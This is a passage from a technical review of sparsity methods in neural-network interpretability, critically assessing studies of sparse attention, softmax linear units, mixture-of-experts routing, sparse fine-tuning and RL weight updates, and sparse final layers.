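Sparse attention was usually a better guide to which internal representations mattered. It was a worse guide to which words mattered in all three transformers, though the drop was large only on IMDb, and it was a better guide in one of the LSTMs. When the researchers measured influence by deleting one word at a time, the transformers' attention agreed poorly with the results even before it was made sparse, and the agreement did not clearly fall afterward. The evidence that sparsity makes attention a worse explanation is therefore fairly weak. Their more cautious conclusion, that nobody should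 assume sparsity makes attention a better explanation, is much better supported.

The study's explanation for the drop also lacks support. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may lead a model to mix more words into each representation, but the spread of influence fell slightly in five of the six comparisons. They also report that influence on the output became more spread out as attention became sparser. The correlations they give, between −0.41 and −0.94, have the wrong sign for that claim, because a larger parameter means sparser attention in their notation.

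All these comparisons rely on estimates of which inputs mattered. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, avoided such estimates by building an image task in which the relevant part of each input was known. Each input was a mosaic of nine small pictures, only one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the model had to identify which of the three it was. The model, which was not a transformer, gave each picture an attention weight and classified the weighted average.

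With softmax, the model was right 95.0% of the time but gave the relevant picture the highest weight only 79.8% of the time. In one simpler example, the model could still be right because it treated one of the three classes as background and recognised that class by the unusual average that resulted. With sparsemax, the model gave the relevant picture the highest weight 91.4% of the time, with no loss of accuracy.

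The gain disappeared when the model averaged features from a hidden layer instead of the pictures (86.2% with softmax, 85.5% with sparsemax). Mixing of inputs can't explain this, since the network computed the hidden features for each picture separately. Sparsemax also made no real difference on a simpler artificial dataset. Sparse attention can evidently point to the right input more often, but Pandey and colleagues found this in only one of four comparisons.

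### Gates with a limit on the loss

Draye and colleagues ask whether sparse attention reduces the number of internal parts involved in a task. They start from pretrained language models. Their method comes from SPARTAN, which Barez and colleagues describe as a transformer that models a world made up of separate objects.

The method adds a gate to every link. The gate Aᵢⱼ between token i and token j is either open (1) or closed (0), and chance decides which. The probability that it opens is

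σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where qᵢ is the query, kⱼ is the key, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A score of 3 opens the gate about 95% of the time and a score of −3 about 5% of the time. The model therefore needs no new weights for the gates, because it already computes queries and keys.

The head then calculates its usual softmax weights and multiplies each one by its gate:

output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d)] V

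Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A closed gate stops token j's value from reaching token i. Token j still has some influence, because softmax is applied before the gate, so a high score for token j lowers the weights of the other tokens.

The remaining weights no longer have to add up to 1, so a head can close all its gates and contribute nothing. An ordinary head must always distribute its full weight among the tokens. In the later layers of GPT-2, a large share goes to the first token, whatever that token is, and a common explanation is that this happens when a head has nothing to contribute. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token is close to zero from the sixth layer onwards, which removes a pattern that could mislead a reader into thinking the first token is important.

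Training has to close gates without ruining the model. Adding up the opening probabilities gives the expected number of links, which changes smoothly as the weights change and so gives training something to reduce. The goal is to make this number as small as possible while keeping the language-modelling loss at or below a chosen limit τ. In practice, training adjusts the model to minimise

expected number of links + λ × (loss − τ)

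and adjusts λ at the same time. When the loss is above the limit, λ rises and predicting text becomes more important. When the loss is below the limit, λ falls and training concentrates on closing gates. The researchers choose only the loss they are willing to accept, and don't have to guess in advance what a link should cost.

GPT-2 had a loss of 3.48 before this training and a limit of 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, started at 2.25 with a limit of 2.29. If the loss rises to these limits, the model's typical probability for the right token falls by about 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo. After training, GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its links and OLMo 0.44%. On a passage of 64 tokens, GPT-2's 144 heads have about 300,000 possible links to the same or earlier tokens. Keeping 0.22% leaves roughly 660, or about ten per token across the entire model, so most heads do nothing for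 most tokens.

Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single H100 chip, which is very little compute compared with training a weight-sparse model from scratch. It updated all of GPT-2's weights but changed OLMo's only through LoRA. This LoRA was not especially small, since at rank 400 it trains about a fifth as many numbers as a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains.

Barez and colleagues, whose survey Draye co-authored, take the results to suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. This is true only of models that have been trained further to adapt. When Draye and colleagues kept only the strongest links in the original models, without further training, performance fell sharply. The original models were therefore using the weaker links, although they could be trained to work without them.

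The texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. In a preliminary test with up to 8,192 tokens, the researchers gave dense and sparse versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model the same amount of further training. The sparse version used about 0.4% of its links and was as good at finding a fact hidden in a long text (91.9%, compared with 91.8% for the dense version).

### Fewer heads and fewer edges

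To compare circuits, Draye and colleagues use activation patching to rank a model's attention heads by their effect on a task. They then keep the top-ranked heads, ablate the rest, and find the smallest number of heads that preserves 90% of the original score gap between the right answer and a wrong one.

In one task, GPT-2 has to continue a repeated sequence. The dense model needed 61 attention heads for this, while the sparse one needed 9. Those nine heads also had cleaner patterns, with each token attending to a single earlier token at a fixed distance. One would expect this pattern from induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came next.

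The other tasks were completing a sentence about two people with the right name, choosing a later year than one already mentioned, and filling in an argument's name in a Python function's documentation. Across these, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. When the researchers ranked the edges between heads instead, the sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. As with the weight-sparse models, part of the drop in edges follows from having fewer nodes. But 4.5 times fewer heads would mean only about 20 times fewer pairs, so a 97-fold drop means the remaining heads must also be less connected.

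The largest reductions come from ranking the parts separately for every prompt, though a circuit for a task should ideally be the same each time. An earlier version of the study, which used GPT-2 and a Llama model, reported 50 to 100 times fewer edges with separate rankings, but only 20 to 50 times fewer with one ranking for all prompts.

The counts also depend on whether ablation uses zero or the average as the replacement value. For each model, Draye and colleagues report whichever gives the smaller circuit. This gives both models their best result, but the two sizes may come from different tests. Zero is a natural choice for a sparse model, whose heads often output exactly zero. Drori also used zero when pruning weight-sparse models, and the resulting circuits often misrepresented the full model.

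Preserving 90% of a score gap is a fairly loose requirement, because a circuit can meet it without reproducing the model's prediction. Suppose the full model gives the right name a score of 9, the wrong name 5 and every other word less than 4. If the circuit gives the two names 3 and −1, it preserves the whole gap of 4, but some other word might now have the highest score. The test shows only that the remaining heads can still favour one name over the other.

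### A changed model with dense MLPs

A small circuit in the sparse model may not describe the original model. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads for the name and year tasks before and after training, and only 40–50% were the same. Individual links overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. The researchers consider this expected, since training is meant to reorganise the computation into simpler paths.

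That is reasonable for anyone who will use the sparse model in place of the original, but someone who wants to know how the original GPT-2 does the task has learned much less. The same problem arises in *Circuit Condensation*, which shrinks the circuit for one behaviour at a time. When the model's weights were frozen, the same search gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 combinations of model and task, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. To test whether the new circuits still described the original model, the study compared them with equally small circuits from the frozen model. The new circuits predicted the original model's errors better in 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible. A similar test on the attention-sparse models would show how well their circuits describe the original models.

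The method also leaves the MLPs dense. An early abstract of the study describes circuits with fewer attention heads and MLPs, but the results include counts only for heads and the edges between them. The MLPs in both GPT-2 and OLMo could change during training, so they could have taken over some of the computation that attention used to do. The head and edge counts would look just as good in that case, even though some of the complexity would only have moved into the MLPs.

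Draye and colleagues partly address this with a second experiment on GPT-2. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the MLPs with units that can write to several later layers, and used them to trace which units influence which others on a given prompt. Influence between units that belong to different tokens has to pass through attention, and in a dense model it may pass through a great many heads at once. Over ten prompts, 90% of such influence could be accounted for with 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links in the sparse model than in the dense one. Analysing a prompt took minutes instead of hours because closed links need no calculation.

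This makes it much easier to see how attention connects the units. But the units belong to the transcoders, which only approximate the MLPs, and the calculation treats the model as linear around one prompt. The calculation shows which units influenced which on that prompt, and the same units might interact differently on another.

### Influential words and internal parts

One of these prompts, `The opposite of "large" is "`, also helps to reconcile the two main studies. The correct continuation is "small". In the sparse GPT-2, five links carry 80% of the influence from the units for "large" to the answer, while the dense model needs more than 40 heads. All five links run from the end of the prompt to the word "large".

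"Small" is the right answer only because the prompt asks for the opposite of "large", but those links show only the dependence on "large". When the researchers examined why the heads attend to "large", they found that units for "opposite" also contribute to the keys at that position. By then, the position evidently held information about both words.

The attention pattern is simpler than before, but it is still a poor guide to which words mattered. Meister and colleagues were trying to identify those words, whereas Draye and colleagues count how many heads and links take part. That number can fall a great deal even if each link carries a mixture of words. The 2021 figures fit this account, since sparse attention usually matched the important internal representations better, even where it matched the words worse.

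The two studies also differ in almost everything else. One trained tiny classifiers from scratch with sparsemax, and the other adapted large language models with gates. Open gates in a large model may identify influential words more reliably than sparsemax did in a small one. Researchers could test this by deleting words from the prompt and checking whether the answer changes most when they delete those the open links point to.

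## Activating only some neurons or experts

A model can also be sparse in its activations, with only some neurons active on a given token, while nearly all its weights stay nonzero. Researchers hope that neurons that are only occasionally active will have narrower roles.

### Softmax linear units

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to make neurons monosemantic by changing the MLP's nonlinear function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function, which acts on each neuron separately, with one that makes the neurons compete:

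SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' inputs, and the function multiplies each input by its own softmax weight. Large inputs suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept that occupies one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes, while one spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favours giving each concept its own neuron.

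Used alone, the function made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step directly after it recovered the lost performance. The researchers compared models with and without the change at five sizes, rating 60 neurons from each model without knowing which one they came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if a rater could find, in a minute or two, one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of such neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

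The added normalisation partly undoes the restriction by rescaling the whole list of activations. If a concept's activations shrank because it was spread over many neurons, they can grow again before reaching the next matrix. The normalisation also cancels the division inside the softmax, so that division changes the activations researchers examine but not the model's output. Normalisation similarly made up for the missing nodes in Drori's pruned circuits.

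One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples to check a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before, especially where the neuron was only weakly active. This check was informal and not blinded, but Barez and colleagues also conclude that the method moves superposition elsewhere rather than removing it.

Elhage and colleagues also later became more pessimistic about their ratings. The raters had seen only each neuron's strongest activations, and a neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to several when weakly active. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore in the share of neurons whose strongest activations are easy to explain, and these neurons may not be monosemantic overall.

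### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer switches whole blocks of neurons on and off. It replaces the usual MLP with many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router, which is a matrix that gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's residual stream, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is a weight calculated from the router's scores. gᵢ is zero for every unselected expert.

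OLMoE-1B-7B, for example, is an open model that uses about 1 billion of its roughly 7 billion parameters on any one token. Each layer has 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each and runs eight experts per token. A token therefore passes through 8,192 of the layer's 65,536 neurons, the same number as in a whole MLP of the dense model OLMo-1B.

Engineers use this design because it lets a model have more parameters without more computation per token. Routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so training usually includes a penalty for uneven use.

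### Superposition in small models

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adds experts to the toy networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*. In its main comparison, each network had to compress 100 features, most of them absent from any given input, and then recover them. The dense network had 20 dimensions, while the MoE networks divided the same number among 4, 10 or 20 experts and activated a fifth or a quarter of the experts at a time.

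To measure superposition, the researchers estimated the number of features per dimension. A fully represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1, so the sum of an expert's squared weights roughly counts its features. They divided this sum by the expert's number of dimensions, then averaged the results across experts, weighting each expert by how much the router used it. A result above 1 means that features share dimensions.

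The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts grew. But the dense network also recovered its inputs more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, though its lead narrowed with more experts. The abstract's suggestion that MoE models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance" is therefore too strong for this experiment.

As the number of experts grew, each one also shrank, from five dimensions to one. A narrower expert has much less room for overlapping directions, so some of the reduction may come from the experts' width rather than the routing. The study uses "monosemantic" to mean that features don't overlap, but such features can still be spread over several neurons, which would leave individual neurons hard to interpret.

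Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert specialised if the router sends it inputs containing particular features and the expert represents those features with little overlap. They trained 100 networks of ten experts each from ordinary random starting weights. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly and 387 represented exactly one. The router used these 387 experts about 10% of the time overall, 18% of the time when their feature was present, and 67% of the time when it was the only feature present.

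The last figure rose to 100% when the researchers set the router's starting weights to assign each expert its own group of features. Even then, 335 experts represented no feature cleanly. Experts in these networks specialise only partly, and their specialisation depends on how training starts. Because the features were independent, the experiment could not show whether experts group related concepts.

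### Single neurons in large models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six MoE models, including OLMoE, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with six dense ones, including two OLMo models and Llama-3.2-3B. They tested 58 concepts that are easy to label automatically, such as verbs, numbers, function calls in code and LaTeX fractions.

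Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. For each concept, they selected the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron works nearly as well as 64, the concept is concentrated in that neuron. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found) and has a maximum of 1.

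Single neurons in the experts often scored close to perfect, considerably better than single neurons in the dense models. The difference was largest when only one neuron was used, and it appeared in all four categories of concept. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to score higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses 2 of its 8.

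It is less clear that routing causes the difference. Herbst and colleagues matched most models by active parameters, so the MoE models had many more parameters in total. They therefore also compared OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B, which is about as large in total and uses about seven times as many parameters per token. OLMoE still did better, so total size alone doesn't explain the result. But they don't say that the two models had the same training data or the same amount of training. Mixtral and Qwen3 also differ in much more than routing, since they come from different companies and their experts have 14,336 and 768 neurons respectively.

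The probing method may also favour MoE models. For each concept, the researchers report the best result from any layer of a dense model, or from any expert in any layer of an MoE model. The reported score is therefore the best of 32 for OLMo-7B and the best of 1,024 for OLMoE, which will usually be higher even if the underlying neurons are equally good.

They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. Their original samples of 5,000 tokens had equal numbers with and without the concept, but filtering can upset that balance. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are punctuation, a classifier that always answers "punctuation" has an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. Rebalancing the samples after filtering would prevent this, but they describe only the initial balancing. A fairer test would also run the dense model's neurons on the same filtered tokens, to separate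 the router's effect from the neurons'.

Two other studies control for more variables. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained small dense and MoE models with equal active parameters on 1 billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the activations of both models to find shared features and features unique to each. The MoE model had far fewer unique features than the dense model, and these were active more often than the shared ones. The researchers conclude that MoE representations are more specialised, but one would expect specialised features to be active less often.

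*Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) presents an MoE model designed to have interpretable neurons. In a pilot with equal compute per token, its neurons scored 0.257 on one interpretability measure, compared with 0.033 for a dense model's neurons and 0.155 for a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model. This supports the idea that routing can improve interpretability when a model is designed for it. However, a standard MoE model predicted text better than both the new model and the dense model.

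### Describing whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it only certain tokens, a single description might cover the whole expert. To find text for such descriptions, Herbst and colleagues looked for tokens at which an expert made a large change to the residual stream, as measured by

gᵢ(x) × ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

This is better than using the router's weight alone, because a selected expert may still output almost nothing. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for the expert based on 20 of its strongest passages and the words it promoted most at its peaks. Another language model then used the label to distinguish 10 more of the expert's strong passages from 10 in which other experts were active.

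Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX environments, another continues text about patents, and an expert in Qwen3 promotes the names of Iranian provinces and districts. Some labels were too narrow. One expert appeared to handle verbs of achievement such as "prevail", but it was also active on ordinary verbs such as "call" and "raise", and its label matched only one in ten of the test passages.

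The researchers also tested whether experts affect the output as their labels suggest. For 30 OLMoE experts, they used the labels to write new prompts, each with a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the last "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked the layer's experts by their estimated direct contribution to the target word's score. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight.

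Ranking in the top eight means little, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any active expert that raises the target word's score at all will rank there. The labelled expert was inactive 80% of the time on prompts written for other experts, but an expert would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens if the router used all 64 experts equally. The experts were also consistently active on prompts written from their own labels, which is stronger evidence. Ablating the experts would test their effect more directly.

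Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than specialising in broad subjects such as biology. Besides the labels, they cite a measure of how much the words an expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was largest when they divided the vocabulary into 5,000 groups, the finest division they tried. However, a finer division would almost always give a higher score, because merging groups can hide differences but cannot create them.

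### One expert, many topics

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) applied the same labelling method in *RouterInterp* and tested the labels on a more typical mixture of text. For each expert, they used 15 passages containing at least one token routed to it and 85 containing none, and required the label to match the context as well as the word. They compared these labels with a list of the 100 tokens that most often activate each expert, and with labels from their own method, RouterInterp. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find up to 45 features that predict when the router will choose an expert, then has a language model combine them into one description.

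| Basis for predicting when an expert is active | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| List of 100 common tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp descriptions | 0.492 | 0.602 |

In OLMoE, 19% of the labels from the earlier method scored zero, and the method's labels scored lower on average than the list of tokens. These scores are not directly comparable with the original scores of above 0.8, because always answering "active" earns 0.67 when half the passages are positive. The original test also used only the passages where an expert had its strongest effect. As with softmax linear units, a description that fits the strongest activity can miss most of the rest.

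Lasy and colleagues argue that no single topic or task would describe most experts well. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one topic would have all its features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17 groups. The average number of groups per expert was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE. Experts are thus somewhat more coherent than chance, but far from having one topic each. For example, one expert was active on both instructions in the C programming language and names of spices.

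Such combinations may be efficient for the same reason as superposition in the toy models. C code and spices rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Neurons inside the expert could still be clean, with different neurons handling the two subjects. But a label such as "C instructions" would be incomplete, and removing the expert could also affect how the model handles recipes.

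### The router, the expert and attention

An accurate label for an expert does not explain why the router chose it. The router calculates its scores from the residual stream, so its choice depends on everything earlier layers wrote there. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes routing to the geometry of these activations, which may or may not follow subject matter. To explain a choice, a researcher would have to find which directions in the stream raised that expert's score and what put them there.

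A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" also does not explain how an expert produces its output. Each OLMoE expert contains 1,024 neurons connected by dense matrices, and a researcher cannot learn from the label which neurons detect an open bracket or how their signals combine. The layer's output is the sum of eight experts' outputs, and the router can select those eight in about 4.4 billion ways. Two experts' outputs may reinforce each other or cancel out, so separate labels may not reveal what the layer does.

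Attention in these models has no comparable restriction. In the elephant example, the expert works only on the residual stream at the last "the", and that word alone gives no reason to predict "room". Attention must first have brought information about the elephant to that position. The label therefore leaves out how the model recognised the idiom's earlier words and moved information about them there.

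## Tuning only selected existing weights

The simplest form of parameter-efficient tuning is a sparse update, which trains a few of the model's existing weights and freezes the rest. Methods differ mainly in how they choose which weights to train.

### Biases, sparse differences and random subsets

Many layers add a bias to their output, a list of numbers that are the same for every input. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only these biases and a new final layer for each task. In the larger version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, this changed 0.08% of the parameters. It matched full fine-tuning on average across a set of language-understanding tasks, scoring 84.2 against 84.1 for full fine-tuning, but did worse on the tasks with the most training data.

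Diff pruning, described in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning* (2020), selects which weights to change during training. For each task, it adds a difference to the frozen weights and penalises its nonzero entries, so that only about 0.5% of the weights change.

*Unfreeze with Care* (2022) extended bias tuning to models that turn sentences into formal queries. Other researchers looked for better ways to choose which weights to tune. One method fine-tunes the whole model, finds the weights that changed most, then starts again and trains only those. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) presented SpaRTA, which instead chooses the weights at random.

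### What a list of changes is good for

Ben-Zaken and colleagues write that full fine-tuning makes it hard to reason about what changed. After a sparse update, a researcher can list every changed weight with its old and new values, and any difference in the model's behaviour must come from those changes. The researcher can also restore the old values, singly or in groups, and see which new behaviours disappear.

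The interpretability claim is limited to this list of changed weights. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones after full fine-tuning gives the same kind of list, but that list includes nearly every weight. The sparse lists are also long. The larger BERT model has about 270,000 biases, and 0.05% of a model with 7 billion parameters is 3.5 million weights.

Biases are probably the easiest weights to interpret. Changing a neuron's bias shifts its input by the same amount on every token, which makes the neuron easier or harder to activate. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that the biases of queries and MLP neurons changed most and those of keys not at all. But the pattern looked much the same for other tasks, so it is little help in understanding any one of them. The key biases didn't change because adding a constant vector b to every key adds q · b to all of a query's scores, and adding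 the same number to every score doesn't change the output of softmax.

### Random weights work nearly as well

SpaRTA gives each weight the same small chance of being trained, except that it freezes the word embeddings and trains all of the new final layer. Rios and colleagues compared it with LoRA at about the same number of trained parameters. The table gives accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

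| Model | Full fine-tuning | Random 0.05% | LoRA, about 0.05% | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 96.9% | 96.3% | 96.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 96.3% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.4% | 97.3% | 97.1% | 94.9% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.1% | 95.8% |

Training only the final layer achieves most of the accuracy on this task, so training random weights could add only a few points. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another with three possible answers, an instruction-tuned Gemma model reached 64.9% with only the final layer trained, 88.6% with a random 0.037% of its weights trained, and 89.0% with LoRA. Across seven language tasks, training a random subset beat LoRA on three with Gemma and on five with Mistral. All the tasks were classification, and it is unclear whether training random weights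 would work as well when a model has to write.

An earlier experiment by Ben-Zaken and colleagues counts somewhat against this result, because the choice of weights did matter. In BERT, a smaller model, training the biases gave an average score of 82.4, while training an equally large random subset of weights gave 78.5. However, training only the final layer gave 62.1, so the random subset still achieved about four-fifths of the biases' improvement over that baseline. The subset also contained only about 100,000 weights, compared with more than 3 million for Mistral, and a larger random sample is more likely to include useful weights.

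If arbitrary locations serve nearly as well as chosen ones, the location of a change is weak evidence about the mechanism. Two researchers who each tuned a random 0.05% of the same model's weights would both probably get a good review classifier, but they would share only about one in 2,000 of their tuned weights. The two models might still work in the same way. Both updates could make the same neuron respond more strongly to "dreadful" by changing different input weights. The researchers would have to compare activations to discover that.

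When training chooses the weights, as in diff pruning, their locations are more informative because they reflect the task in some way. But the same change might also have been possible in other weights. Rios and colleagues cite a finding by Yu and colleagues that one can randomly discard up to 99% of the changes made in full fine-tuning without much effect on performance.

### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

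In reinforcement learning (RL), a model typically produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the higher-scoring ones. The usual procedure does not limit how many weights can change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after RL and found that 68.5–96% of the weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning, which usually trains on answers written in advance by people or other models, left only 6–15% unchanged.

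The changes were spread almost evenly across layers and matrices, and were far from low-rank. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same ones, compared with 37% expected by chance. They also retrained a model from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed before. It ended up with nearly identical weights and did slightly better on the test problems. These results suggested that RL works through a small, fairly stable part of the model, which would be an obvious place to look when trying to explain what the model learns from RL.

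Much of the sparsity turned out to come from rounding. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. A weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00008, and a typical RL step is about 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction. The training program usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which these small steps add up. In the runs that *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured, more than 99.4% of the weights in that copy changed, even though the bfloat16 version looked sparse.

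Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) had already tested this directly in *RL's Razor*. They ran the same training in 32-bit precision and got a model that performed identically, but its weight changes were not sparse. The model evidently didn't need to keep most of its weights unchanged to learn the task.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that the sparsity is a "surface artifact" but argue that rounding can't fully explain it. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted any difference up to 0.00001 as no change, which can miss real changes in very small weights. Using a test suited to bfloat16, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RL, still far more than after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear.

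Different RL runs nevertheless changed many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from the same starting weights, using different data and methods. In the query matrix of one middle layer, 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. They attribute this to the structure of the original weights, which steers RL towards some regions and away from others. To test this, they rotated weight matrices without changing the model's function, and the overlap fell to the level expected by chance.

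The rotated model computes the same function as the original, but RL changes weights in different places. The locations of the changes therefore depend partly on the coordinates in which the weights express the function, which makes it harder to infer a mechanism from those locations.

A list of changed weights is still valid for the bfloat16 model, which is the one people run, because a weight that rounds to its old value cannot contribute to any new behaviour. But rounding makes small weights more likely to be on the list, because they need a smaller change to reach the next stored value.

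*Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging RL-trained models, partly connects the sparse changes to what happens inside the model. It reports that RL concentrates its updates on a few key neurons, which then become very active, and that most of the changes are in the middle layers. This fits poorly with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the changes are spread evenly. Explaining the model's behaviour would require finding out what those neurons respond to and whether restoring their old weights removes what the model learned from RL.

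### Everything downstream of a changed weight

Suppose a researcher finds the changed weight that matters most, and it connects an MLP neuron to a residual channel. The direct effect is simple, since the change adds an amount to that channel in proportion to the neuron's activity, but as with LoRA, the effect then passes through later layers that are still dense. In a model with 32 layers of 10,000 neurons each, a change in the first layer can affect 310,000 neurons in the others, and attention can carry it to later tokens. An explanation of the new behaviour has to include whichever of these parts pass the effect on, and a list of changed weights doesn't include their frozen weights.

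In practice, sparse updates for different tasks may interfere little with each other. Rios and colleagues added two to the same Gemma model, one for judging sentiment and one for grammar, each covering 1% of the weights. With a separate final layer for each task, the combined model did both tasks slightly better than the two separate models. This result doesn't show which frozen parts of the model each update uses.

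### Refitting only the last layer

The final layer has no frozen layers after it, so the effect of each of its weights is easy to follow. In a classifier, this layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the features the earlier layers compute. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, froze the earlier layers and fitted a new, sparse final layer. ResNet-50, the image classifier they used, has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its original final layer has about 2 million weights.

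They fitted the new layer with the elastic net, an older statistical method. For predicting a number, it chooses the weights β that minimise

½ × average squared error + λ [ ½(1 − α) Σβⱼ² + α Σ|βⱼ| ]

and for classification it uses a different measure of error with the same penalty. The sum of absolute values drives many weights to exactly zero, and raising λ generally removes more of them. Wong and colleagues fitted layers for a whole range of λ and kept the sparsest one with accuracy within 5% of the best.

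On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 20–30 features per class reduced accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%. They also refitted BERT models that classify film reviews and detect toxic comments. In the review model's original, dense layer, the five features with the largest weights alone gave 53.1% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, and removing them made almost no difference. With the sparse layer, five features gave the full 90.4%, and removing them reduced accuracy to 50.9%. Looking only at the largest weights would therefore have been misleading in the dense layer but not in the sparse one.

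### Tests with people

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people understood the sparse layers better, which few studies of sparsity do. These tests all used image classifiers that were not transformers, and the participants were online workers without special training.

In the main test, each person saw pictures of what five of the features for a class respond to, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then had to choose which of three photographs the model would give the highest probability of belonging to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Both layers use the same underlying features, but five features are a large part of what the sparse layer uses for a class and a tiny part of what the dense one uses. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from people seeing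 more of what went into the sparse layer's decision.

In a second test, people looked at photographs that strongly activated a feature and tried to describe what the photographs had in common. They succeeded in 20% more cases for features from the sparse layer. Some of the patterns were in the background, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" or water for "snorkel". When the researchers edited these patterns into other photographs, the sparse model's answer changed accordingly, and in some cases the dense model's did too.

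The third test examined the sparse model's errors, more than 30% of which disappeared when the researchers set a single feature to zero. People who saw the misclassified photographs without any labels said that the main feature of the wrong class was present in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. This suggests that people can often see why the model went wrong. The test doesn't show that sparsity helped, because it didn't include a comparison with a dense layer.

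For BERT, the evidence comes from automatic tests. One toxicity detector had been trained further to stop it treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of abuse. Its new sparse final layer revealed that it now treated them as evidence against abuse. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse version classify them as harmless 74.4% of the time and the original dense version 62.2% of the time, so the sparse layer had exposed a real fault in the original model. The sparse layer does not explain how BERT's frozen layers compute the features responsible.

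## Low-rank adapters compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a second, much narrower path beside each matrix it adapts. Everything the model learns during fine-tuning has to pass through these paths, so a researcher can try to interpret them directly instead of listing changed weights, which is of little use with LoRA.

### What an adapter reads and writes

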